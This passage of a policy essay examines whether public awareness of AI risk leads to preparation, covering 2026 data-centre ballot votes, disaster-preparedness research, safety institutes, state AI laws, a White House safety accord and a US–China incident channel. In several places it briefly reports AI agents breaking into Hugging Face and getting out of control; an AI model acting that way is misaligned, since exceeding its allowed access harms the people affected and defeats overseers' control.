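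After officials finished counting, National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reported 41 measures in ten states, with voters choosing new limits or requirements in 40. Totals vary slightly, probably because people define data-centre measures differently. Ballotpedia, an encyclopedia of American politics, lists measures for the whole year. Using that list, McCauley (2026) reported in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that 46 of the 47 votes held by 13 November had limited development, and that four more were due in December.

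Relatively few of these were bans. Despite its headline, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted at least six places that had banned construction outright. Many others limited only large facilities, typically those using more than 25 megawatts, or imposed a temporary halt of about 180 days.

Voters gave reporters mostly local reasons. In Ohio, which had about half of the measures, people told the radio station WVXU that they feared higher electricity bills, noise, pollution and heavy water use, and disliked how little officials had told them (*Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, said people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door (Mother Jones, *Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). Keith Durkin,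 a professor at Ohio Northern University, found the same worries about bills and the electricity grid in cities, suburbs and farming areas (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026).

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that hardly anyone names AI as the country's main problem, but NBC named the subject and let voters choose more than one factor. Because NBC combined AI and data centres, it is impossible to tell how many voters were thinking about their electricity bills. The Tom's Hardware article *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributed the backlash more to the cost and noise of data centres than to AI itself.

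Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 800 people, was the exception. Residents voted 325 to 105 against a proposal to require an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. The mayor disputed that this was simply a vote for data centres, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). A councillor told The Straits Times (*US midterms*) that the measure might have led a developer to take its data centre, and the taxes from it, out of the town's jurisdiction. So local finances mattered in Harwood too. Michael Swartz, who had led the campaign for the measure, thought the official ballot wording was so unfavourable that "even I would've voted no".

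The measures are not obviously premature if they are judged as rules about noise and electricity, because engineers can measure a building's noise and power use, and a 180-day halt is easy to reverse. Some of the limits may be badly chosen, though. Critics quoted by the National Law Review say that the 25-megawatt threshold has no clear technical basis and relies on old data about the size of facilities. Some measures are also hard to undo. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres that use a lot of water, unless voters reverse it, and a campaigner in Monterey Park, California, told Governing that future councils could not overturn the ban residents approved there in June.

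Local limits on data centres are poorly suited to governing transformative AI. Ohio projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead, and developers can build the next ones elsewhere. New limits may even help companies that already own data centres by reducing competition. A limit can therefore be reasonable for other purposes and still do almost nothing to slow AI down, so the count of 46 local victories is a poor measure of progress towards that goal.

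The votes do show that organised voters can beat an industry with much more money. Data Center Resistance, a group on the winning side, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much lower, the side that spent more lost. But these voters could see a cost on their monthly bills, and nobody can see a cost of superintelligence that way.

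The complaints about secrecy recall Europe's experience with unlabelled soya. Swartz said that construction in Harwood began less than a month after residents learned of the project. People who learn of a decision after it has been made can ask for little except a halt. Companies that want to avoid bans may therefore do better to tell neighbours early, although the Danish example suggests that success is not guaranteed.

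Fear of advanced AI has influenced data-centre policy more directly in Congress. The first finding in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders drafted in March, is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences from unchecked AI. The bill would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public. The ban would therefore affect more than AI, since most data centres also serve ordinary internet uses. Supporters can defend the bill as a way of forcing Congress to act, but existing data centres could still train new models in the meantime.

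### Delay as a goal

Some people who fear advanced AI would not mind much if a ban were badly designed. They hope for a moral backlash that makes building such systems shameful, and they think any delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe. Shame could lead talented programmers to work elsewhere in the software business and make investors worry about their reputations. Companies that supply chips, cloud computing or legal services could drop AI developers as customers. Legislators would then find it easier to pass laws, and governments would find it easier to agree on a treaty, because the public would already regard the work as wrong.

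People who hold this view find support in two precedents. After the gas attacks of the First World War, governments agreed in 1925 to ban the use of chemical weapons. In January 1998, less than a year after scientists in Scotland announced they had cloned Dolly the sheep, 19 European countries signed an agreement against human cloning. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person since.

Human cloning is a better precedent than chemical weapons, since the prohibition on cloning came before the harm and has held. The ban on chemical weapons came only after gas had killed tens of thousands of soldiers, and Italy broke it in Ethiopia ten years later. Banning cloning also required little sacrifice, because hardly anyone wanted a clone and no large industry depended on making them, whereas over a billion people use ChatGPT.

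The argument for delaying advanced AI despite almost any drawback compares the lives a delay would save with the lives it would lose. Suppose a one-year delay would lower the chance of human extinction by half a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 40 million lives on average. Suppose also that the delayed AI would have prevented a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. The delay would then lose six million lives, far fewer than it saved. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who thinks delay reduces the risk even slightly can accept a clumsy ban.

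The calculation holds only if delay reduces the risk, and it reverses if delay increases the risk. Delay could increase the risk if, as Astral Codex Ten warned, shame held back only the more careful developers. A backlash might also drive away safety researchers, many of whom work for the companies the public would be condemning. A year without AI progress is useful only if people use it to work on alignment or build institutions.

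A moral backlash is also harder to reverse than a law. A legislature can raise a threshold or let a moratorium expire, as the Cambridge council did, but it has no such direct way to remove a stigma. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, after decades of popular opposition, while it was still burning coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. If AI developers found a convincing way to make their systems safe, they might have similar trouble persuading a public that had come to see them as villains.

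## Whether awareness leads to preparation

People who know about a danger often fail to prepare for it. The best evidence comes from studies of natural disasters, because researchers can compare what households think about a flood or an earthquake with what they have done to prepare for it.

### The risk perception paradox

*The Risk Perception Paradox* (Wachinger, Renn and colleagues, 2013) reviewed research on how people respond to floods, droughts, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, wildfires and landslides. It found that people who see a high risk may still choose not to prepare. Personal experience of a hazard and trust in authorities and experts had the largest effect on how risky people thought the hazard was. Media coverage, age, education and income mattered less.

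*Do first responders and populations perceive risks similarly?*, a comparison of seven countries, sums up three explanations for why people who know about a risk may not prepare for it. Some accept the risk, because living by a river seems worth an occasional flood. Some feel unable to do anything about it and leave the job to others. The rest would like to act but lack the money or the skills. Trust can either encourage or discourage preparation. People who trust the authorities are more likely to believe a warning, but a family that trusts the engineers who built its flood wall has less reason to buy insurance.

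The same reasons could stop people from preparing for AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may decide the benefits are worth the risk, and someone else may assume the government is handling the danger. But household preparation is only a rough guide to preparing for AI, because no household can test a model before its release. A voter can sensibly leave that job to the government, as long as officials have some reason to do it. Officials can also fail in the same ways as households. They may value the benefits more than safety, expect companies to deal with the danger, or have no staff who understand it. President Trump described the technology in November 2026 as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which sounds close to accepting the risk.

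Awareness still helps people prepare. *Psychological influences and implications for household disaster preparedness*, a systematic review, calls risk perception a crucial factor in whether families prepare. The effect of risk perception varies with the kind of preparation, and with whether people are thinking about how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be. Part of the effect is on what families intend to do, such as evacuate, and people do not always follow through.

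Clearer warnings may not close the gap between awareness and preparation. According to *Risk, Transformation and Adaptation*, many people are unprepared more because they think about their surroundings and the hazards in them differently from the officials who warn them than because of poor communication. Taking part in the planning may help more. *The difficult path from perception to precautionary action* describes an attempt to use participatory modelling, in which local people help to model a problem. The aim was to plan flood basins and the relocation of a dike along the Danube and its tributaries in Germany. The paper concludes that taking part in this way can help people move from seeing a risk to acting on it. The residents who studied gene-splicing for the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a similar experience.

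### Computers, pandemics and smallpox

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so in 2000 a computer might mistake "00" for 1900. Programmers had warned about this since the 1970s. By 1999 the problem was in the news worldwide, and some families were storing food and water. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. The United States had a presidential council to coordinate the work and a law protecting companies that shared information about the problem in good faith.

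There were few serious failures. One of the worst was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

People still argue about whether the work was necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that countries, schools and small businesses that did little also had few problems, and he thought much of the spending had been wasteful. Defenders of the effort reply that these latecomers depended less on computers and could use software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers. Both sides may be partly right. The Sheffield error shows that the fault could do real harm in an important system, but repairs to many office computers could have waited until something broke.

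Of the three cases, this one best fits the idea that awareness leads to preparation, but it had unusual advantages. Everyone knew the date, programmers knew how to make the repair, and a company that did nothing would bear much of the cost itself. Transformative AI has none of these advantages, so the case is weak evidence that awareness is sufficient. It is also evidence that wide awareness isn't necessary, since the US Social Security Administration began its repairs in 1989, years before most people had heard of the problem. Publicity probably mattered more for organisations that started late.

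Governments heard many warnings about pandemics before 2020. In 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic among the gravest dangers on its national risk register, and a 2016 exercise called Cygnus showed that the country could not cope with a severe one. In September 2019 an international panel, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, warned that the world was not ready. When Covid-19 arrived a few months later, American hospitals ran short of masks, partly because the government had never replaced most of the respirators it handed out during the swine flu pandemic of 2009.

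This is strong evidence that awareness among officials and experts is not enough, but weaker evidence about voters. Most people had heard of pandemics, if only from swine flu or the film *Contagion*, but hardly anyone considered them one of the country's main problems, so governments were under little pressure to prepare.

South Korea was under more pressure. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there, and the public blamed the government for its slow response. The country then changed its law to let laboratories quickly start using new tests in an emergency, and in early 2020 it began large-scale testing within weeks. This fits Wachinger and colleagues' finding that experience matters a great deal, but it is less encouraging for people who hope that warnings alone will have the same effect.

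Some of the most valuable preparation for Covid-19 owed little to public demand. American government scientists had studied coronaviruses for years, which helped them and Moderna design a vaccine within days of seeing the new virus's genetic sequence.

The American stockpile of smallpox vaccine is a clearer example of preparation without public demand. Health workers had eradicated the disease by 1980, but in the 1990s a defector described how the Soviet Union had turned the virus into a weapon. President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a biological attack, and discussed the danger with a group of scientists in 1998. In 2000 the government ordered 40 million doses of a new vaccine, although no popular movement had asked for it. No industry had a reason to oppose the order.

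Some kinds of preparation, such as an agency buying vaccine, do not require wide public awareness. But the United States expanded its vaccine stockpile to cover its whole population only after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, when terrorism was constantly in the news.

Stockpiling vaccine is also only part of being prepared. In 2003 the US government hoped to vaccinate up to 500,000 health workers against smallpox in advance, but only about 40,000 came forward. Preparations can also lapse without anyone objecting when few people know about them. When mpox, a disease related to smallpox, reached the United States in 2022, millions of doses of a newer vaccine had expired, and the national stockpile held only a few thousand ready to use.

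### What preparing for AI would consist of

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe the path to harm in five steps. A developer builds an AI system with some new ability, the system spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and the harm leads to wider damage. Limits on training or releasing models act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues use the word "adaptation" for measures that act on the other three. Avoidance makes dangerous uses rarer, defence makes them less likely to cause harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. They give these examples, among others:

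| | Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions |
| Defence | AI tools that find and repair security flaws | Human approval, audits and protection for whistleblowers |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid | Powers to remove harmful AI decision-makers |

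Adaptation becomes more important as models get cheaper to train, because governments cannot supervise every small developer. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement limits on AI systems, not replace them. The off switch that MIRI wants acts on development, so it would be a form of preparedness but not adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues use the term.

A society that wants to adapt has to identify risks, choose responses, then carry them out and measure whether they work. It then has to start again, because AI keeps changing. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to do all this. A society can also be well informed and still fail at the last step, and they point out that it took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers. They give three reasons for such failures:

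- Too few people share an understanding of what to do.
- Institutions lack money, skills or ways to make people act together.
- Countries do not coordinate.

People in government, companies, universities and nonprofits need this understanding, and "often" the general public does too. On this account, public awareness is sometimes necessary, but informing everyone does not by itself meet the other two requirements.

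Any country's resilience is hard to assess. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure it, and notes that coping with a shock can mean preserving existing institutions or changing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described current efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

### The safety institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute began as a taskforce with £100 million in government funding, announced in April 2023, a month after the open letter calling for a moratorium. The money was at first meant largely to help Britain build and use its own AI models. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed the statement on extinction a few days later. In June the government put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like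 AI". The taskforce turned to testing models for dangerous abilities and became an institute that November, when Britain hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same week.

Experts and company leaders seem to have been the main influences on the decision to create an institute, which makes it a success for expert persuasion. ChatGPT and the public letters had made it possible for a prime minister to take up AI without looking eccentric, but there is little sign that voters demanded an institute. The leading companies supported the idea, so the government did not need pressure from voters to overcome company resistance.

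The institutes build capacity by employing people who can test models, but at first they depended on the companies' cooperation. In May 2024 Bernardi and colleagues noted that the British institute had not received access to leading models before their release. One reported reason was the difficulty of coordinating with institutes in several countries. Later that year the British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, by agreement with the companies. Trump's administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI but kept the American institute, which was founded under Biden, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute may have survived because an agency with useful staff is harder to get rid of than a rule.

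### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Republicans tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, and then withdrew from the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

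Leicht credits popular opposition for this, but state officials mattered too. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against the moratorium, which would have reduced their power. Blackburn was worried about children online and about Tennessee's musicians, whom a state law protects from AI imitations of their voices. Senators were also less strongly opposed than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once his deal had collapsed. Warnings about superintelligence had little visible influence.

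Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions mainly determine policy on issues that get little public attention. They expect this to favour the technology lobby, so they want campaigns to draw more public attention to AI. The Senate vote only partly supports their argument. Few Americans ranked AI high among the country's problems, yet the lobby lost, in part because some of its opponents were elites themselves.

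The vote preserved the states' power to build capacity, much as Collingridge would have advised, but it did not build any. That power was not secure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The RAISE Act and SB 315

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed that December to sign it in return for amendments. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers.

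Polls found that most New Yorkers supported the act, and one of its two main sponsors, Alex Bores, has a degree in computer science. But the industry had more influence over the final text. After companies lobbied Hochul, the negotiated version cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and dropped a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Public support may have helped the act to pass, but it did not protect the provisions that companies disliked most. Few of the supporters polled can have known those provisions existed. Leicht would expect this result when the public supports regulation in general without following the details.

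Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that recent break-ins by AI agents helped prompt a wave of state laws. Those break-ins cannot explain why New York's legislature acted, because it passed the RAISE Act a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They may better explain Illinois's law, since legislators there acted later and had more incidents to consider.

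An audit can build more capacity than a published plan because someone outside the company checks whether the company has kept its promises. Audits require people who understand AI models, and California passed laws in autumn 2026 to create a process for validating these auditors. The New York and Illinois laws mainly help with the first step of adaptation, identifying risks. A report that arrives within 72 hours will do little good unless the agency receiving it has the staff and powers to respond.

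### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to set up an internal team to ensure the monitoring works. An outside auditor would check the results, and a committee of independent board members would oversee both. Trump called this "self-policing". President Biden had also obtained voluntary promises from AI companies in July and September 2023.

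Incidents and companies seem to have driven the accord. OpenAI's agents had repeatedly got out of control that summer, and Amodei had called for outside evaluators 17 days before the signing. Voters may have mattered indirectly, since the midterm elections were five weeks away. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence in the technology. Public worry can therefore push companies to make promises, but those promises can restore confidence whether or not the companies keep them.

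When it was signed, the accord did little more than signal concern, but it has since become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders will be able to check some of this, but the accord is still voluntary, and it says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, includes many of the same steps.

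The accord could also conflict with competition law. Its signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. More public awareness would not solve this problem, because courts or legislators have to decide what kinds of cooperation to allow.

In October, Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. A good report could help the government decide how to respond, but someone would still have to carry out those decisions.

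### The US–China channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. China confirmed this the next day in nearly the same words, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two presidents had ended their summit without a formal agreement on AI.

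The channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings. If American AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure by accident, the American government would need a quick way to convince China that it had not ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, said it was unclear how either government could currently do this, and called a hotline "a step in the right direction".

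Officials created the channel after a summer of accidents and public warnings from people in the industry. American voters may have made the idea more attractive to Trump, but China's leaders agreed to it without facing competitive elections. This is further evidence that governments can begin to prepare without pressure from voters. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, thought Trump felt free to talk because he was confident that the United States was ahead. Chan considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

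Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication about the safety risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both men had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

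A hotline adds capacity only if both sides know when to use it and somebody answers. Before the November meeting, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would sit at each end. The second question is worrying because in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary. Russia and the United States had done better at the end of 1999, when both worried that faulty computers might give a false warning of a missile attack. Officers from the two countries watched the warning data together at an air force base in Colorado.

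## Whether early warnings lose their force

Preparations can stall when the public loses interest, and people who hear a warning for years without seeing the disaster may stop believing it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, raised this problem in 2023, when warnings about extinction were widely reported. He feared that the people giving them had been "too successful too soon".

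Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that AI capable of threatening humanity was probably more than 10 years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30, but colleagues outside the field had gathered from the press that it was close. He imagined how the warnings would look in 2028 if AI had by then brought large benefits and some ordinary harms, but nothing near a catastrophe. People would remember 2023 as a silly panic, and the politicians who had taken it seriously would be embarrassed. The real danger might then be just beginning, but leaders would be harder to persuade a second time.

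He did not think it had been wrong to raise the alarm, since even a danger decades away might need that much support early on. He suggested that campaigners:

- say openly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, that it may well take more than a decade, and that work should start now because it might come sooner and there is a lot to do;
- avoid gloating, because they could lose the public argument again within five years;
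- cooperate with researchers who study AI's existing harms, who might well look like the ones who were right by 2028, on shared aims such as outside evaluation and legal liability;
- remember that most AI researchers probably still disagreed with them;
- plan for a backlash against politicians who had spoken up.

One reader replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years off, AI would be doing impressive things in 2033, so the warnings would seem more reasonable by then. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader expected impressive products to have the opposite effect, because people would enjoy them, see no disaster and conclude that the "doomers" had delayed something wonderful. A third answered that AI would also cause more visible harm as it spread, which would keep people uneasy. Someone else pointed out that campaigners against nuclear war and climate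 change had kept people listening for decades, although their worst predictions had not come true.

### The issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs had described how public interest in a problem fades even when nobody has discredited the warnings. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that Americans rarely concentrate on one domestic problem for long, and that their attention usually goes through five stages:

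1. Before the public notices, conditions are already bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people are confident that the country can soon solve the problem.
3. People realise what a solution would cost. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but millions of people like driving them.
4. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject that threatens them, and others get bored. By then a newer problem is usually attracting attention.
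5. Interest returns only now and then, but it stays higher on average than before the problem was discovered. Agencies and programmes created at the height of concern usually survive.

Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course if most people did not suffer from it directly, if a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and if it was not exciting, or no longer was. Extinction from AI fits the first condition, since nobody has suffered from it yet. It also fits the second, because over a billion people use AI and rich companies sell it. It fits the third less well, because there is always more dramatic news about AI, which could return the public to the second stage repeatedly.

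Downs relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. In almost every policy area, these changes had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the peak of public concern. In the five areas they compared, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

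This supports Downs's claim that a burst of attention has lasting effects, though the measure is crude because it counts abolishing an agency as activity, just like founding one. Education, one of the five areas, was busiest in the 1970s, the last decade in Peters and Hogwood's data, so there is no later period to compare.

Downs's main example, the environment, fared better than his theory might suggest. Congress passed major laws on air and water pollution in the early 1970s, and the Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970, still exists. A later article in the magazine Resources found large majorities of Americans of every class deeply committed to a safe and healthy environment, even though most knew little about the laws protecting it. News coverage was less steady, and Meadows (1995) complained that journalists first exaggerated environmental dangers, then looked for doubters,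 and finally lost interest except on Earth Day. She expected the subject to become fashionable again.

### Disasters that did not happen

Donella Meadows was also the lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a computer model to argue that growth in population and industry would run into shortages and pollution. Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that the warnings of 2023 would come to share the book's reputation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) includes the book in a long series of failed prophecies, and notes that food, metals and fossil fuels are now far more abundant than when it came out. But the book expected growth to reach its limits within a hundred years, so the deadline people often mock it for missing is still decades away.

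According to the same article, most wealthy countries in the 1970s required industry to clean up its pollution. If a warning persuades governments to prevent a disaster, people may later cite its absence as proof that the warning was wrong. Something similar happened after programmers fixed the year 2000 bug in computers around the world.

Palladium offers a history of past fears as a reason to be suspicious of popular fears about technology, including AI. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations feared worldwide fallout, overpopulation and nuclear winter. But this history is also evidence that failed warnings don't make people stop listening, since each new fear still found a large audience. Interest in any particular danger was shorter-lived. Palladium says that anxiety about nuclear winter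 faded mainly because the Cold War and the disarmament campaigns ended, and the press had little reason to bring it up.

### What false alarms do

Weather forecasters must decide how often to risk a false alarm, so they have studied the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people ignore later warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports on a survey of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they took shelter. The paper concludes that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown".

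The economists Simmons and Sutter, however, found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where recent warnings had more often been false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

Both findings may be right. The surveys in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) recorded what people said they did, and people who say they take shelter may still do so too slowly. Areas with many false alarms may also have other problems, such as storms that are harder to forecast.

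A controlled experiment avoids that difficulty. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one in which volunteers received temperature forecasts and advice about when to salt roads against ice. For one group, 29 of 45 recommendations to use salt were false alarms (64%), and for another, 38 of 56 were (68%). The second group trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made worse decisions, though the effect was moderate. This group also received more recommendations, so the effect may partly reflect people growing tired of frequent warnings.

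False alarms about AI could do more damage than these studies suggest. A country that needlessly halts an industry loses far more than a family that spends half an hour sheltering from a tornado that never comes. Tornadoes also strike often enough that people remember why the warnings exist.

Failed warnings about AI are harder to identify. The best-known appeals of 2023 (the open letter, the statement on extinction and Yudkowsky's article in TIME) gave no date for a catastrophe, but some people still count every powerful model released without a disaster as a failed prediction. Proposed rules can add to this impression. In 2023 the nonprofit The Future Society recommended strict precautions for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, although Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download. People may misremember such a recommendation as a prediction of disaster.

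This research gives some support to Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice to admit uncertainty. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) tells agencies that openness can reduce scepticism and increase trust, but it also says that warnings become less effective at prompting people to act early when a hazard has had many false alarms.

### An illustrative example of timing

How much fading attention matters depends on the years needed to prepare (*P*), the years that public attention lasts (*A*), and the years until transformative AI arrives (*T*). The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that a campaign starts today and that preparation advances only while the public is paying attention.

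| *P* | *A* | *T* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | Ready with a year to spare |
| 4 | 6 | 15 | Ready in year 4, but attention ends in year 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | Half ready when attention ends |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | Only three-quarters ready when the technology arrives |

Early outreach clearly helps in the first case, because a campaign that began two years later would finish a year too late. In the last case, even an immediate campaign could not complete the work in time.

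In the second case, the country is ready if its preparations outlast public attention. But if companies get every new law repealed as soon as voters lose interest, the campaign was wasted. It would then have been better to start between years 9 and 11, because that would have left enough time to finish the preparations and people would still have been paying attention in year 15.

One campaign is not enough in the third case. A second campaign, starting in year 5, could finish the work by year 7 if the first one's results had lasted.

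Repeated outreach is also useful when nobody knows *T*. Suppose that *P* is 4, *A* is 6, companies can undo everything once attention ends, and *T* is equally likely to be 5 or 15. A single campaign, whether it starts now or in year 10, has a 50% chance of leaving the country prepared. Campaigns at both times would prepare it in either case. But if the first makes people so sceptical that the second holds their attention for only three years, the second ends with the work a year short, and the chance falls back to 50%. So the "cry wolf" effect matters most when the wait is long and the first campaign has little lasting effect.

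Peters and Hogwood's results suggest that real preparations usually last longer than the laws in this example, and some, such as the smallpox vaccine stockpile, need little public attention to begin with. So a campaigner who expects a long wait has good reason to ask for agencies and trained staff while the public is paying attention.

### From Bletchley to late 2026

For a while, events followed Downs's stages fairly closely. In November 2023, governments at the Bletchley Park summit agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) called their declaration an important step forward. The series of summits reached Paris fifteen months later. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, described that meeting as a turn to "boosterism" that abandoned the caution of earlier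 summits.

Some of the ridicule that Ó hÉigeartaigh expected also came. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* said the headlines of 2023, including a TIME cover about the end of humanity, had reached "absurd levels". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who also wants much more work on safety, made a more serious complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argued that predictions of AGI within two or three years had drowned out calmer ones and given AI companies more power than they deserved.

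Attention then returned on a larger scale. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post on X had more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million views. In Fortune's assessment, the size of the audience and the political climate had changed more than the argument.

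These figures show that three years of warnings had not made the subject too stale to spread, but they do not show that more people were convinced, since a view on X may mean only that someone scrolled past. Contrary to Ó hÉigeartaigh's prediction, sceptics doubted Anthropic's motives more than they mocked old forecasts. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the company, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people called this a blunder or a marketing trick, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

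The attack on Hugging Face in July had probably helped to prepare this audience. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an online post written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed its users, had predicted something similar, arguing that careless releases would keep frightening people and that each scare would give safety researchers another chance to explain the danger. If so, campaigners do not have to hold public attention continuously, as long as they are ready when it returns.

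The post also warned that opinion could split along party lines, as it had on climate change, where many Americans became more sceptical while the scientific evidence grew stronger. By September 2026 Democrats were already much more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too fast. A partisan split could weaken later warnings even if there had been no false alarms, because people might reject them out of loyalty to their party.

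### How long the wait might be

These events do not settle whether Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry is justified, because the 2028 he imagined has not arrived and forecasters still disagree widely about when to expect AGI. In July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimated that a "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028 and a fuller version in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gave much later dates. Its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of prediction) in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100.

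Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much harder test than Metaculus's weaker version. The institute has also said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. None of these dates is a prediction of catastrophe, and AI could transform society before or after it meets a particular definition of AGI.

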